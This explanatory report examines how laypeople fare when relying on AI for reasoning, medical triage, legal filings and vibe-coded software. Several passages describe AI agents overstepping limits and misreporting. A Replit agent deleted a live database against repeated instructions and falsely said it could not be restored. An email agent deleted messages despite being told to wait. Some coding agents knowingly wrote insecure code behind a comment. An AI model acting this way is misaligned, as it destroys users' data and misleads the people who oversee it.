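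On average, the people who knew less about AI considered it less capable and less ethical than the others did, and they feared it more. According to Tully and colleagues, a sense of magic drew them to it when AI did something that seems to need a human mind, such as judging whether a joke is funny. For tasks that do not seem to need distinctly human qualities, the relationship reversed, and people who knew more about AI were the keener users.

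Willingness to use AI is different from overconfidence in its answers, but it affects how often overconfidence can do damage. If two people are equally bad at spotting errors, and one consults a chatbot ten times a week and the other twice, the first has five times as many chances to act on a wrong answer.

Subject experts can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards, the programmers believed AI had cut their working time by about 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

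The slowdown finding is probably out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR considers them unreliable and thinks the real time savings are probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

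A programmer who claims a 20% saving today may therefore be about right. The first trial still shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping or hindering them. But METR did not recruit beginners for comparison, and experienced programmers may have little experience with AI tools.

### Why AI's help might inflate confidence

One proposed cause of overconfidence is the fluency of chatbot answers. People who struggle with a problem often suspect that they got it wrong, but with a chatbot they can get a wrong answer without any struggle. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) summarises research which suggests that instant, fluent answers weaken this suspicion and discourage checking, especially among novices. Experts can still rely on their knowledge of the subject.

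Neat formatting may have a similar effect. In Khurana and colleagues' PowerPoint and Excel study, 14 of the 16 participants assumed the improved assistant was right because its answers were well formatted, but it was often wrong.

The AI Fluency Index (Anthropic, 2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. About 12% produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. In those conversations, users gave more direction at the start than in the others. For instance, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or question the model's reasoning (3.1 points).

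Users may have trusted these products because they looked finished. Anthropic also suggests that users may have checked them outside the chat, such as by running an app or showing a document to a colleague, and that facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout. The company has not yet compared new users with experienced ones, and it did not measure anyone's confidence.

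Another proposed cause is that people ask once and accept the reply. Aalto University states that most participants in the logic experiments rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per question, and suggests that a longer exchange might have given them a better sense of how well they were doing. But the preprint records 11,944 prompts from the 246 people in the first experiment, or about 2.4 per question, though a few participants who sent many prompts could have raised the average. Most of the prompts were near-copies of the question. Nobody varied the number of prompts experimentally, so it is not known whether sending more would have improved people's estimates.

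A sycophantic model could also inflate users' confidence by agreeing with their mistakes. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time and asks a chatbot to confirm each answer. The chatbot agrees with 95% of the right answers but also with 60% of the wrong ones. When it agrees, the chance that the user is right is 0.57/(0.57 + 0.24), or about 70%. If the user believes that the chatbot would agree with only 10% of wrong answers, they will put the chance at 0.57/(0.57 + 0.04), or about 93%, which is 23 points too high.

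Sycophancy probably explains little of the overestimation in the logic experiments. In the first experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, 59% of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, typically by pasting in the question, and only about a fifth said they had used it to check their own answers. A chatbot cannot flatter users by agreeing with answers it has not seen. But the researchers did not vary how agreeable the chatbot was, so the experiments cannot show how much sycophancy contributed.

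Finally, people may mistake the model's competence for their own, an error sometimes called the "LLM fallacy" (for large language model). *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that a novice with AI can produce work that looks just like an expert's, because the system supplies part of the competence. Novices who judge their own ability by the quality of that work will overrate themselves.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, provide some support for this idea. In one experiment, they asked 300 participants to plan events such as a camping trip and randomly chose who would receive AI advice. Those who received it became more confident in both themselves and the AI. The researchers had deliberately removed an important step from the AI's plans, and people who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans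 but tended to miss key information. Still, people who say they felt confident planning a trip with a chatbot's list may not think they could have done as well alone.

In the first logic experiment, people estimated that they had got 16.5 problems right with ChatGPT and would have got 11.6 right without it, so they credited it with about five. They also thought that ChatGPT alone would have got nearly 18 right, when it actually averaged 13.7. Much of their overconfidence therefore seems to have come from overrating the model. Practice can correct that belief only if users find out which answers were wrong. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year without checking its answers may know no more about its errors than a beginner.

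## What happens when laypeople rely on chatbots for medical and legal answers?

Users often never find out which of a chatbot's answers were wrong. Errors are easier to identify in medicine and law, because doctors can agree on what a set of symptoms probably means, and anyone can look up whether a court case exists. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in medicine and, in law, from a long list of court decisions about filings that cited invented cases.

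### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the right next step for each. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache, which points to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, such as what the student was studying. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each set of symptoms.

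The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in the autumn of 2024 and asked them to imagine they were the patient. Participants chose one of five next steps, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

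When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right next step 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right next step in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group chose the right next step about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. For example, if chatbot users named one a third of the time, the control group would have done so about 47% of the time. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

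The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models alone and the people using them. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favors answers that list more conditions. Participants named only 1.33 on average. The comparison with the control group is more reliable because people in every group wrote their own answers.

### What went wrong in the conversations

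Much of the information never reached the models. All three named a relevant condition less often when a person described the symptoms than when the model received the whole scenario.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed, and users mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that could have pointed to gallstones. Doctors interview their patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter.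 Several participants also asked closed questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which kept the model from suggesting anything else.

The models also made mistakes. Twice, a model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the user gave more detail, and two other times a model focused its answer on one unimportant term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number to a participant in Britain.

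In one example, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important sign of a bleed. Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency between very similar messages, but the first user had left out something that mattered. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis.

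Participants also failed to recognise many correct suggestions. The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, roughly twice as often as participants did in their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Copying every suggestion would have roughly doubled their score, but about two thirds of the conditions on that list would have been wrong.

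Two users seem to have judged the advice as they would a person's, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others were more careful. One withheld a symptom and later used it to test the model's suggestions, and another corrected Llama 3 after it misread the signs of a kidney stone.

Participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes, even though they had named fewer relevant conditions. Nobody told them the right answers, so they had no way of knowing they had done worse.

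The trial recruited a cross-section of UK adults, so its main results do not separate people who were new to chatbots from regular users. The participants were also not ill. A person with real stomach pain can feel where it hurts and has a stronger reason to get the answer right, but may be too frightened to think clearly. In real life, the rate of omissions could be higher or lower.

### Newer models

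The models in the trial are now roughly two or more years old, and current ones have more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues doubt that this knowledge alone will fix the problem, because it was a poor predictor of how well people did with a model's help. They tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the conditions used in the trial. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

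Simulated patients were not a good substitute for human participants either. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did, and it did well on different scenarios than they did.

Tests without patients leave open what happens when laypeople rely on chatbots. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that this test made the model choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. They tried five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on messages written in the style of a patient, and attribute the failures to the exam format. Their objection is reasonable, since people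 do not normally consult a chatbot by multiple choice. But no patient wrote the messages, so the experiment cannot show what real people would leave out.

Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This chatbot asks the questions, so it may avoid the omissions that caused problems for the Oxford participants. However, the study had no comparison group, and people at home do not have a physician watching.

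### A case of bromide poisoning

In August 2025, doctors at the University of Washington published the case of a 60-year-old man with bromism, a form of poisoning that was common in the early 20th century. The man was worried about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*. He bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of table salt for three months. Sodium bromide is a former sedative now used mainly for purposes such as cleaning. He arrived at an emergency room hearing and seeing things that were not there and claiming that his neighbour was poisoning him, according to 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*.

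The doctors could not verify what the man had typed or what ChatGPT had replied. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) infers from the timeline that he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but the wording of his question matters more. Bromide was a fair answer if he asked which chemicals can replace chloride without saying he meant to eat one, but dangerous advice if he asked what to put on his food instead of salt. Asking ChatGPT again would not show what it told him, because the models have changed and even the same model can answer the same prompt differently.

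Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI, when asked about the case, pointed to its terms, which state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Someone looking for a salt substitute may not think they are seeking treatment.

One poisoning does not show how often such things happen, and Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) says newspapers sensationalised the report. A small survey, Yun and Bickmore's *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), gives some idea of how people normally treat health advice from chatbots. Of the 63 respondents who used chatbots for health information, 12 had cross-checked what they were told and 30 had followed it. Both rates were lower than for information from search engines, health websites or social media,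 so people may check chatbots less partly because they act on them less.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers support arguments by citing earlier court decisions. A chatbot can invent a decision, complete with judges and quotations, and a person who cites it in a filing may misstate the law to the court. Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with such hallucinations. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

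Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reviewed the 1,492 American entries and found that 885 involved self-represented people and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

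The worldwide count has started to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools are largely responsible. The latest figures could still rise if he finds more decisions from those months.

These numbers do not show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, or whether the rate is higher for laypeople than for lawyers, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group makes. If the 885 American cases had come from 20,000 AI-assisted filings by self-represented people, and the 587 from 100,000 by lawyers, the rates would be 4.4% and 0.6%. If the two totals were swapped, the rates would be 0.9% and 2.9%, and lawyers would have the higher one.

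The database also leaves out every invented case that nobody noticed. Its description says that it does not track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court, and the total is probably large. The Decoder describes a study by MIT and University of Southern California researchers that found AI-generated text in one in five complaints. The study also found that the share of US federal civil cases brought by people without a lawyer rose from about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. But Charlotin himself does not think there are that many hallucination cases, all things considered.

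Some people who represent themselves in court benefit from AI. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen better pleadings from them. But Scanlon also described a brief that at first seemed to make a lot of sense but cited cases that did not exist. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, quoted in Willison (2025), is not surprised that people who cannot afford a lawyer depend on free or cheap AI tools.

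### The excuses and the penalties

*Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) lists the usual responses when a court discovers an invented case, but does not count how often each occurs: people apologise, blame a subordinate, blame the AI tool or deny it. These explanations also come from people who face a penalty, so they are weak evidence of what those people believe.

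In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers $5,000 for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The judge found they had acted in bad faith, partly because they later made misleading statements to the court. Later that year, a disciplinary judge in Colorado suspended a lawyer named Crabill for a year and a day, but required him to serve only 90 days. According to Vaquill's account of the ruling, Crabill discovered the problem before a hearing, did not alert the court and falsely blamed an intern.

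*United States v. Farris* (2026) is closer to a case of "the AI did it". A lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI legal tool from Thomson Reuters, which also owns the research service Westlaw. The appeals court said the risk of errors remains even when a trusted legal company makes the tool. A 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) supports this, finding that specialist research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

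A lawyer who signs a filing in a US court is responsible for its contents, whichever tool supplied them. Blaming the AI for a fake case is therefore not a defence, even though the AI often did make the case up.

Some lawyers have got into further trouble by correcting only some of the errors AI introduced. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute in Delaware, the lawyers admitted that they had used AI to revise a brief without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, points out that they had removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon court called a similar correction a coverup, after the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims that depended on them. The financial penalties came to $110,204, the largest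 in the database for a US case involving a lawyer.

Courts have been more lenient, or have said they would be, when people own up. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

Self-represented people seem to pay penalties less often than lawyers. Vaquill found a fine or an award of costs in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* had earlier found at least 24 self-represented people with monetary sanctions, though one had to pay more than $66,000. Charlotin explained that hallucinations are often only one factor in these penalties, since many of these litigants also bring vexatious lawsuits.

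### Why professionals fail too

Lack of legal knowledge cannot fully explain why people cite invented cases, because checking that a decision exists takes almost no legal training. Anyone can paste a citation into the free lookup tool on CourtListener, a public archive of court decisions. The lawyers skipped this easy check, whereas many participants in the Oxford trial did not know which symptoms to mention or which suggestion to believe.

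Legal knowledge matters more for errors a lookup tool cannot find. A chatbot may cite a real case for a point the case does not make, or rely on a decision that a higher court has overturned. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up. A self-represented person would probably miss such mistakes, and the court might too. A drop in invented cases therefore does not mean that legal answers have become equally reliable in other ways.

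Medical training does not fully protect people either. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 licensed physicians worked on skin conditions with an AI assistant, without being told beforehand that some of its answers were wrong. The assistant made the physicians more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when they should not have.

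Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study with a pattern similar to theirs, in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one and worse than the model alone. In both studies of doctors, the doctors gained something from AI, while the laypeople in the Oxford trial gained nothing over a web search. Subject knowledge may explain that difference, but the studies used different tasks and models, so they cannot show how much it helps.

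## What happens when people who cannot program build software or run AI agents?

People who cannot program cannot check software by reading its code, whereas a layperson can check a court case by looking it up. Non-programmers can run the software to see whether it does what they wanted, but many serious faults don't show while a program is working normally.

Vibe coding means making software by describing it to an AI without reading the code it writes. The term dates from February 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of developers who "forget that the code even exists", a line quoted in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). Some people now use it for any programming with AI, according to *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026). The same paper cites the chief executive of Replit, which sells a vibe-coding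 tool, as claiming that 75% of its users never write a line of code. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) reports that users of Lovable, a similar company, numbered more than eight million in early 2026 and created over 100,000 applications a day.

Suppose a café owner asks an AI for a booking page and gets one that lets any visitor download the whole customer list. The owner tests it by making a booking, but this doesn't reveal the flaw because the booking arrives just as it would with a safe page. The customers whose phone numbers leak never chose to trust an AI. An agent that managed the bookings could also delete them all, permanently if there were no backup.

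### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a venture capitalist, spent more than 100 hours building an app with Replit's AI agent and posted about his progress on X. He wanted "a commercial grade app", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Around the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

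Lemkin had told the agent to stop changing the code. SaaStr, the business community he was building the app for, counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the agent could still change the live data, because Replit used one database for both testing and real customers. SaaStr admits that it never suspected the database was shared, which a professional developer would probably have asked about.

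The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and it restored the data. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described the feature, but according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin also posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked". This explanation came from the same model that had just made up a fact about backups, so it is poor evidence of why the agent ran the command, although many retellings present it as a confession.

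A separate test database would have prevented the loss, because an agent without access to the live data could not have deleted it. Replit announced such a database within days. Writing the instructions in capital letters made the agent more likely to comply but could not guarantee that it would.

### Apps left open to strangers

In *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters*, published by the research group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) mentions an entrepreneur who vibe-coded a tool to sort his tax returns and publicly exposed his tax credentials. Kayser-Bril covers the case in one sentence and does not explain what the entrepreneur asked for or how the credentials got out.

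One common security failure occurs when a program needs a password or key to connect to another service and the AI writes it into the code. Anyone who can see the published code can then copy it. Deng and colleagues found a project whose instructions told the agent to make a key safe to publish by disguising it with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. The agent did so. This cipher is very easy to break, but someone who has never had to protect a key may think it is secure.

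Other makers have left whole databases open. An official vulnerability record from 2025 describes sites generated by Lovable whose database access rules were inadequate, which let strangers read users' data without logging in. The Daily Perspective's *The App That Looked Fine and Wasn't* (2026) reports that the entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 flaws in one app that Lovable hosted and showcased. The app exposed 18,697 user records, some about schoolchildren. Rules limiting each user to their own records would have prevented this kind of exposure, but makers have to know that such rules exist to ask for them.

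An app can expose data even when its code has no faults. In May 2026 the security company Red Access said it had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with four popular tools, including about 5,000 that contained sensitive corporate data. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting, and search engines had listed many of the apps. Hopper argues that many employees who build such apps do not realise they are publishing software.

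Axios confirmed several of the exposures, including an app with a shipping company's vessel movements. The total of 5,000 is less certain, because some apps may contain realistic sample data. PPC Land reports that Red Access contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen apps, who confirmed that they had exposed data. Even if the total is correct, it is about 1.3% of what Red Access found.

In Every's *I Vibe Coded a Security Risk*, a writer describes a near miss. In early 2026 she had Claude build an app that stores samples of writing its users admire. She then wanted to let other people's AI agents connect to it. She consulted a friend, an experienced engineer, passed his explanation to Claude and told it, roughly, to do the safe version. Claude built the connection, ran its own checks and reported that the work was done. She confirmed that an agent could connect, then published it.

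Months later she asked a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to review the code. It found that anyone could register through the connection, though there was no sign that anyone unauthorized had. It had not occurred to her to test for this when she checked whether the right agent could get in.

People can also be too quick to blame vibe coding for a leak. Commentators blamed it when the dating-advice app Tea leaked about 72,000 images in 2025, including selfies and identity documents. But the company said, in a statement quoted by Willison, that the data was in an old storage system and dated from before February 2024, a year before the term "vibe coding" existed.

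### The agent that emptied an inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she connected her main email account to OpenClaw, an agent running on a Mac mini at her home. She asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent began deleting messages, and when the stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect, she ran to the computer to shut it down.

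Yue had tried the agent on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She attributes the failure to the much larger size of her real inbox. A model can take in only so much text at once, and when a long session approaches that limit, the agent's software compresses the earlier part. Yue said her instruction to wait was lost in this compression. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find.

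Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, Goldman (2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt. The agent then apologised and promised that it would not happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, but it could lose that promise just as it had lost the original instruction. Permission to read email but not delete it would have been enough for the task, and would have prevented any deletion even if the agent forgot its instructions.

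Yue called it a "rookie mistake". It was understandable, since a careful person would test on a small inbox first, but that test couldn't reveal a fault that appears only with a large inbox.

### What can a beginner check?

Catching errors by reading AI-written code takes more knowledge than a first programming course provides. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li et al., 2025) tested 32 students who had completed exactly one such course. For each of five short functions, the students read a description of what the function should do and predicted the correct output for three inputs. They then read code that an AI had written for the same problem and predicted its actual output. Half of the AI-written functions contained errors.

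Students got all three predictions right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the code. Even when they understood the description, they misread the code 58% of the time.

One exercise called for a function that reverses each word in a list and then sorts the list. Given "cab" and "tea", it should return "aet" and "bac". A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting, so it returned "tea" and "cab". A student who skims the code and trusts it will answer "aet" and "bac". At some point, 29 of the 32 students gave the output they expected from the description instead of the output the code produced. The researchers had told them that the code might contain bugs, and only three students said they had assumed it worked.

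The code came from Code Llama, a model from 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that does not make their code easier to read. More than half of the students came across unfamiliar features of the programming language, such as a shorthand for reversing a word. They also could not run the code, and running it would have exposed the faulty function at once. But running an app does not reveal that its database is open, and real apps are far longer than these functions. The typical vibe-coded project that Deng and colleagues collected has about 8,250 lines. A writer for Telos News ended up with 234,000 lines of tax software, could not tell whether it was any good, and published the code so that programmers and tax professionals could judge it.

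In early 2026, *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, divided equally into non-developers, novice programmers and professionals. All three groups were about equally aware that AI-written code can look right and hide problems. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who said they never check were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to give up on fixing a fault because they could not understand the code, and more likely than professionals to ask the AI again instead of looking for the cause. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* cites an extreme case in which a user pasted 31 error messages in a row back into the tool.

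People reported their own habits, and professionals may feel more pressure to say they check. The differences were also modest. When the researchers accounted for how much people programmed without AI and how long and how often they had vibe coded, the three labels no longer predicted their habits. People who spent more hours programming without AI checked more often, which suggests that programming practice matters more than job title.

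### How insecure is vibe-coded software?

People worried about AI-written code before vibe coding existed. In a 2022 experiment by Perry and co-authors, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The models from that time are long obsolete, so newer measurements are a better guide to today's software.

The most detailed study is by Deng and colleagues, who searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for projects in which an AI had made at least 90% of the changes and written at least 90% of the lines. They found 9,041, mostly websites, and picked 200 at random from those that were live online. They used AI tools to search these for weaknesses, and two of the researchers then examined the code and the live site to confirm that an attacker could exploit each weakness.

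Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed flaw. The researchers found 1,186 confirmed flaws in total and rated about two thirds of them high or critical in severity. In 64% of the apps, people could reach data or functions that should have been off limits.

More than half of the flaws (658) broke a security rule that the user had not mentioned, such as scrambling passwords before storing them. This is also underspecification, but the user can hardly avoid it. Someone who has never heard of scrambling passwords sees nothing wrong, unlike the student who forgot the rounding rule for the grocery bill but could see the correct total on the screen.

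Another 50 flaws came from work the agent had put off. In one app, the code contained a note to add the password check later, but nobody did, so anyone who typed in a registered user's email address could log in as that user. A further 72 depended on a step the agent had left to the user. One agent saved backups of a database, assuming the user would keep them private, but the user published them along with the code.

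The study cannot show that AI made these apps less secure, because the researchers did not audit comparable apps written by people. They also did not know how well the apps' makers could program. One of the two tools covered, Claude Code, is popular with professionals, so the 91% figure is not specific to beginners.

Evidence comparing AI with human programmers is mixed. Kayser-Bril cites a 2023 study that found no significant difference in the number of critical mistakes. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) reports a finding by the security company GitGuardian that AI-assisted changes to public code in 2025 leaked passwords and keys at twice the rate of changes by human developers. If beginners rely on AI more than professionals do, some of that gap may reflect the users' inexperience.

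Deng and colleagues also ran an experiment on what makes flaws more or less likely. For 70 of the flaws, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again. They tried eight set-ups, three times each. The baseline set-up gave GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model, a short prompt of the kind a non-expert might write.

| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw came back |
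|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Prompt asks for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent receives a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 45.7% |

The best prompt simply asked for production-ready code, which took no expertise. The detailed technical prompt did worst. Deng and colleagues think it led the agent to follow the specification too literally and use less of its own judgement about security. A beginner who copies an expert-sounding prompt from the internet could therefore end up with a less secure app than one who asks in plain words.

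The improvement still leaves a lot of risk. Suppose an app has six places where such a flaw could appear, each independently of the others. With the baseline prompt, the chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.743⁶, or about 83%. Asking for production-ready code lowers it to 1 − 0.89⁶, or about 50%. The real figures for a typical app could be lower, because the researchers tested only situations in which an AI had already gone wrong once.

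In about a fifth of the runs where a flaw came back, the agent explicitly identified the risk but wrote the insecure code anyway. Often it added a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem, and a user who never opens the code won't see the comment.

### Do the incidents add up to a trend?

In March 2026, Kayser-Bril had yet to find a study of how language models affect the digital security of people who do not program. He asked computer repair shops whether customers came in after following bad instructions from a chatbot. Shops in Bonn and Schweinfurt had seen no such case. Alexey Lavrov, who repairs computers in Munich, had seen several. People with a damaged hard drive had followed a chatbot's instructions to run tests and restart the machine repeatedly, which can make the damage worse.

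Research since then has not measured how often non-programmers come to harm. The survey by Fawzy and colleagues covers habits, and the audit by Deng and colleagues covers code. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review published in July, found that 78% of the 144 sources it used on this point discuss novices or non-programmers. It recorded only whom each source was about, so it does not show whether novices fare worse than experts. An earlier study, *Vibe coding* (2025), concluded that expertise was essential to vibe coding well, but acknowledged that none of the people in the videos it analysed was a non-programmer.

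News reports cannot supply the missing rate, just as the database of invented court cases could not, and both leave out whatever nobody noticed. At 100,000 new Lovable apps a day, if one in every 10,000 had a serious leak, there would be about 3,650 serious leaks a year, enough for a steady run of alarming stories even though such leaks would be rare.

Successes rarely make the news. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes one, in which a primary-school teacher wrote a specification in Romanian, had the AI build the app, tested it and got its bugs fixed. The tool made significant mistakes, but she got the app she needed. She is not a typical beginner, since she was already skilled with AI tools and is one of the paper's authors. A working app is also not necessarily secure.

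The best-known victims are not typical beginners. Yue, who lost her email, is an AI safety director. Amazon had a 13-hour outage in December 2025 that some reports attribute to an AI tool, though Amazon disputes this. Reporters have a reason to prefer such cases, because a mistake that happens to an expert is more newsworthy than the same mistake happening to a shopkeeper.

Inexperience may matter most after something has gone wrong. Yue knew she could stop the agent by ending its processes on the Mac mini. Someone who knew only how to message it would have kept typing "stop" while it continued deleting.

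## How often is the user's input the cause of a failure?

Many of the accidents with vibe-coded apps and agents, such as the deletion of Lemkin's database, had more than one cause. The most direct measurement of how often users contribute to failures comes from ordinary chatbot conversations.

### A quarter of a million conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations that people had on Claude's website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation, and software grouped similar answers. To protect users' privacy, the researchers could see only the groups and their sizes, not the conversations. Anthropic ran the software and could check the study for accuracy and for private or sensitive information, but otherwise had no say in the findings.

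One question was whether the conversation contained any "friction, breakdown, difficulty, or misalignment". Friction here is broader than failure, because it includes unmet expectations and repeated clarification as well as wrong answers and misunderstandings. For example, a conversation contains friction if someone asks for a wedding speech, finds it too long, and gets a good one after asking for a shorter version.

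Claude found friction in 49.7% of the conversations and then described where it came from.

| Source of the friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 19.4% | 9.6% |
| The model | 38.6% | 19.2% |
| A vague request that the model then misread | 42.0% | 20.9% |

When the user alone caused the friction, it was nearly always by giving too little detail. Hostile intent accounted for only 0.6% of conversations with friction. The model's share came mostly from things it could not do (28.5%) and hallucination (8.3%).

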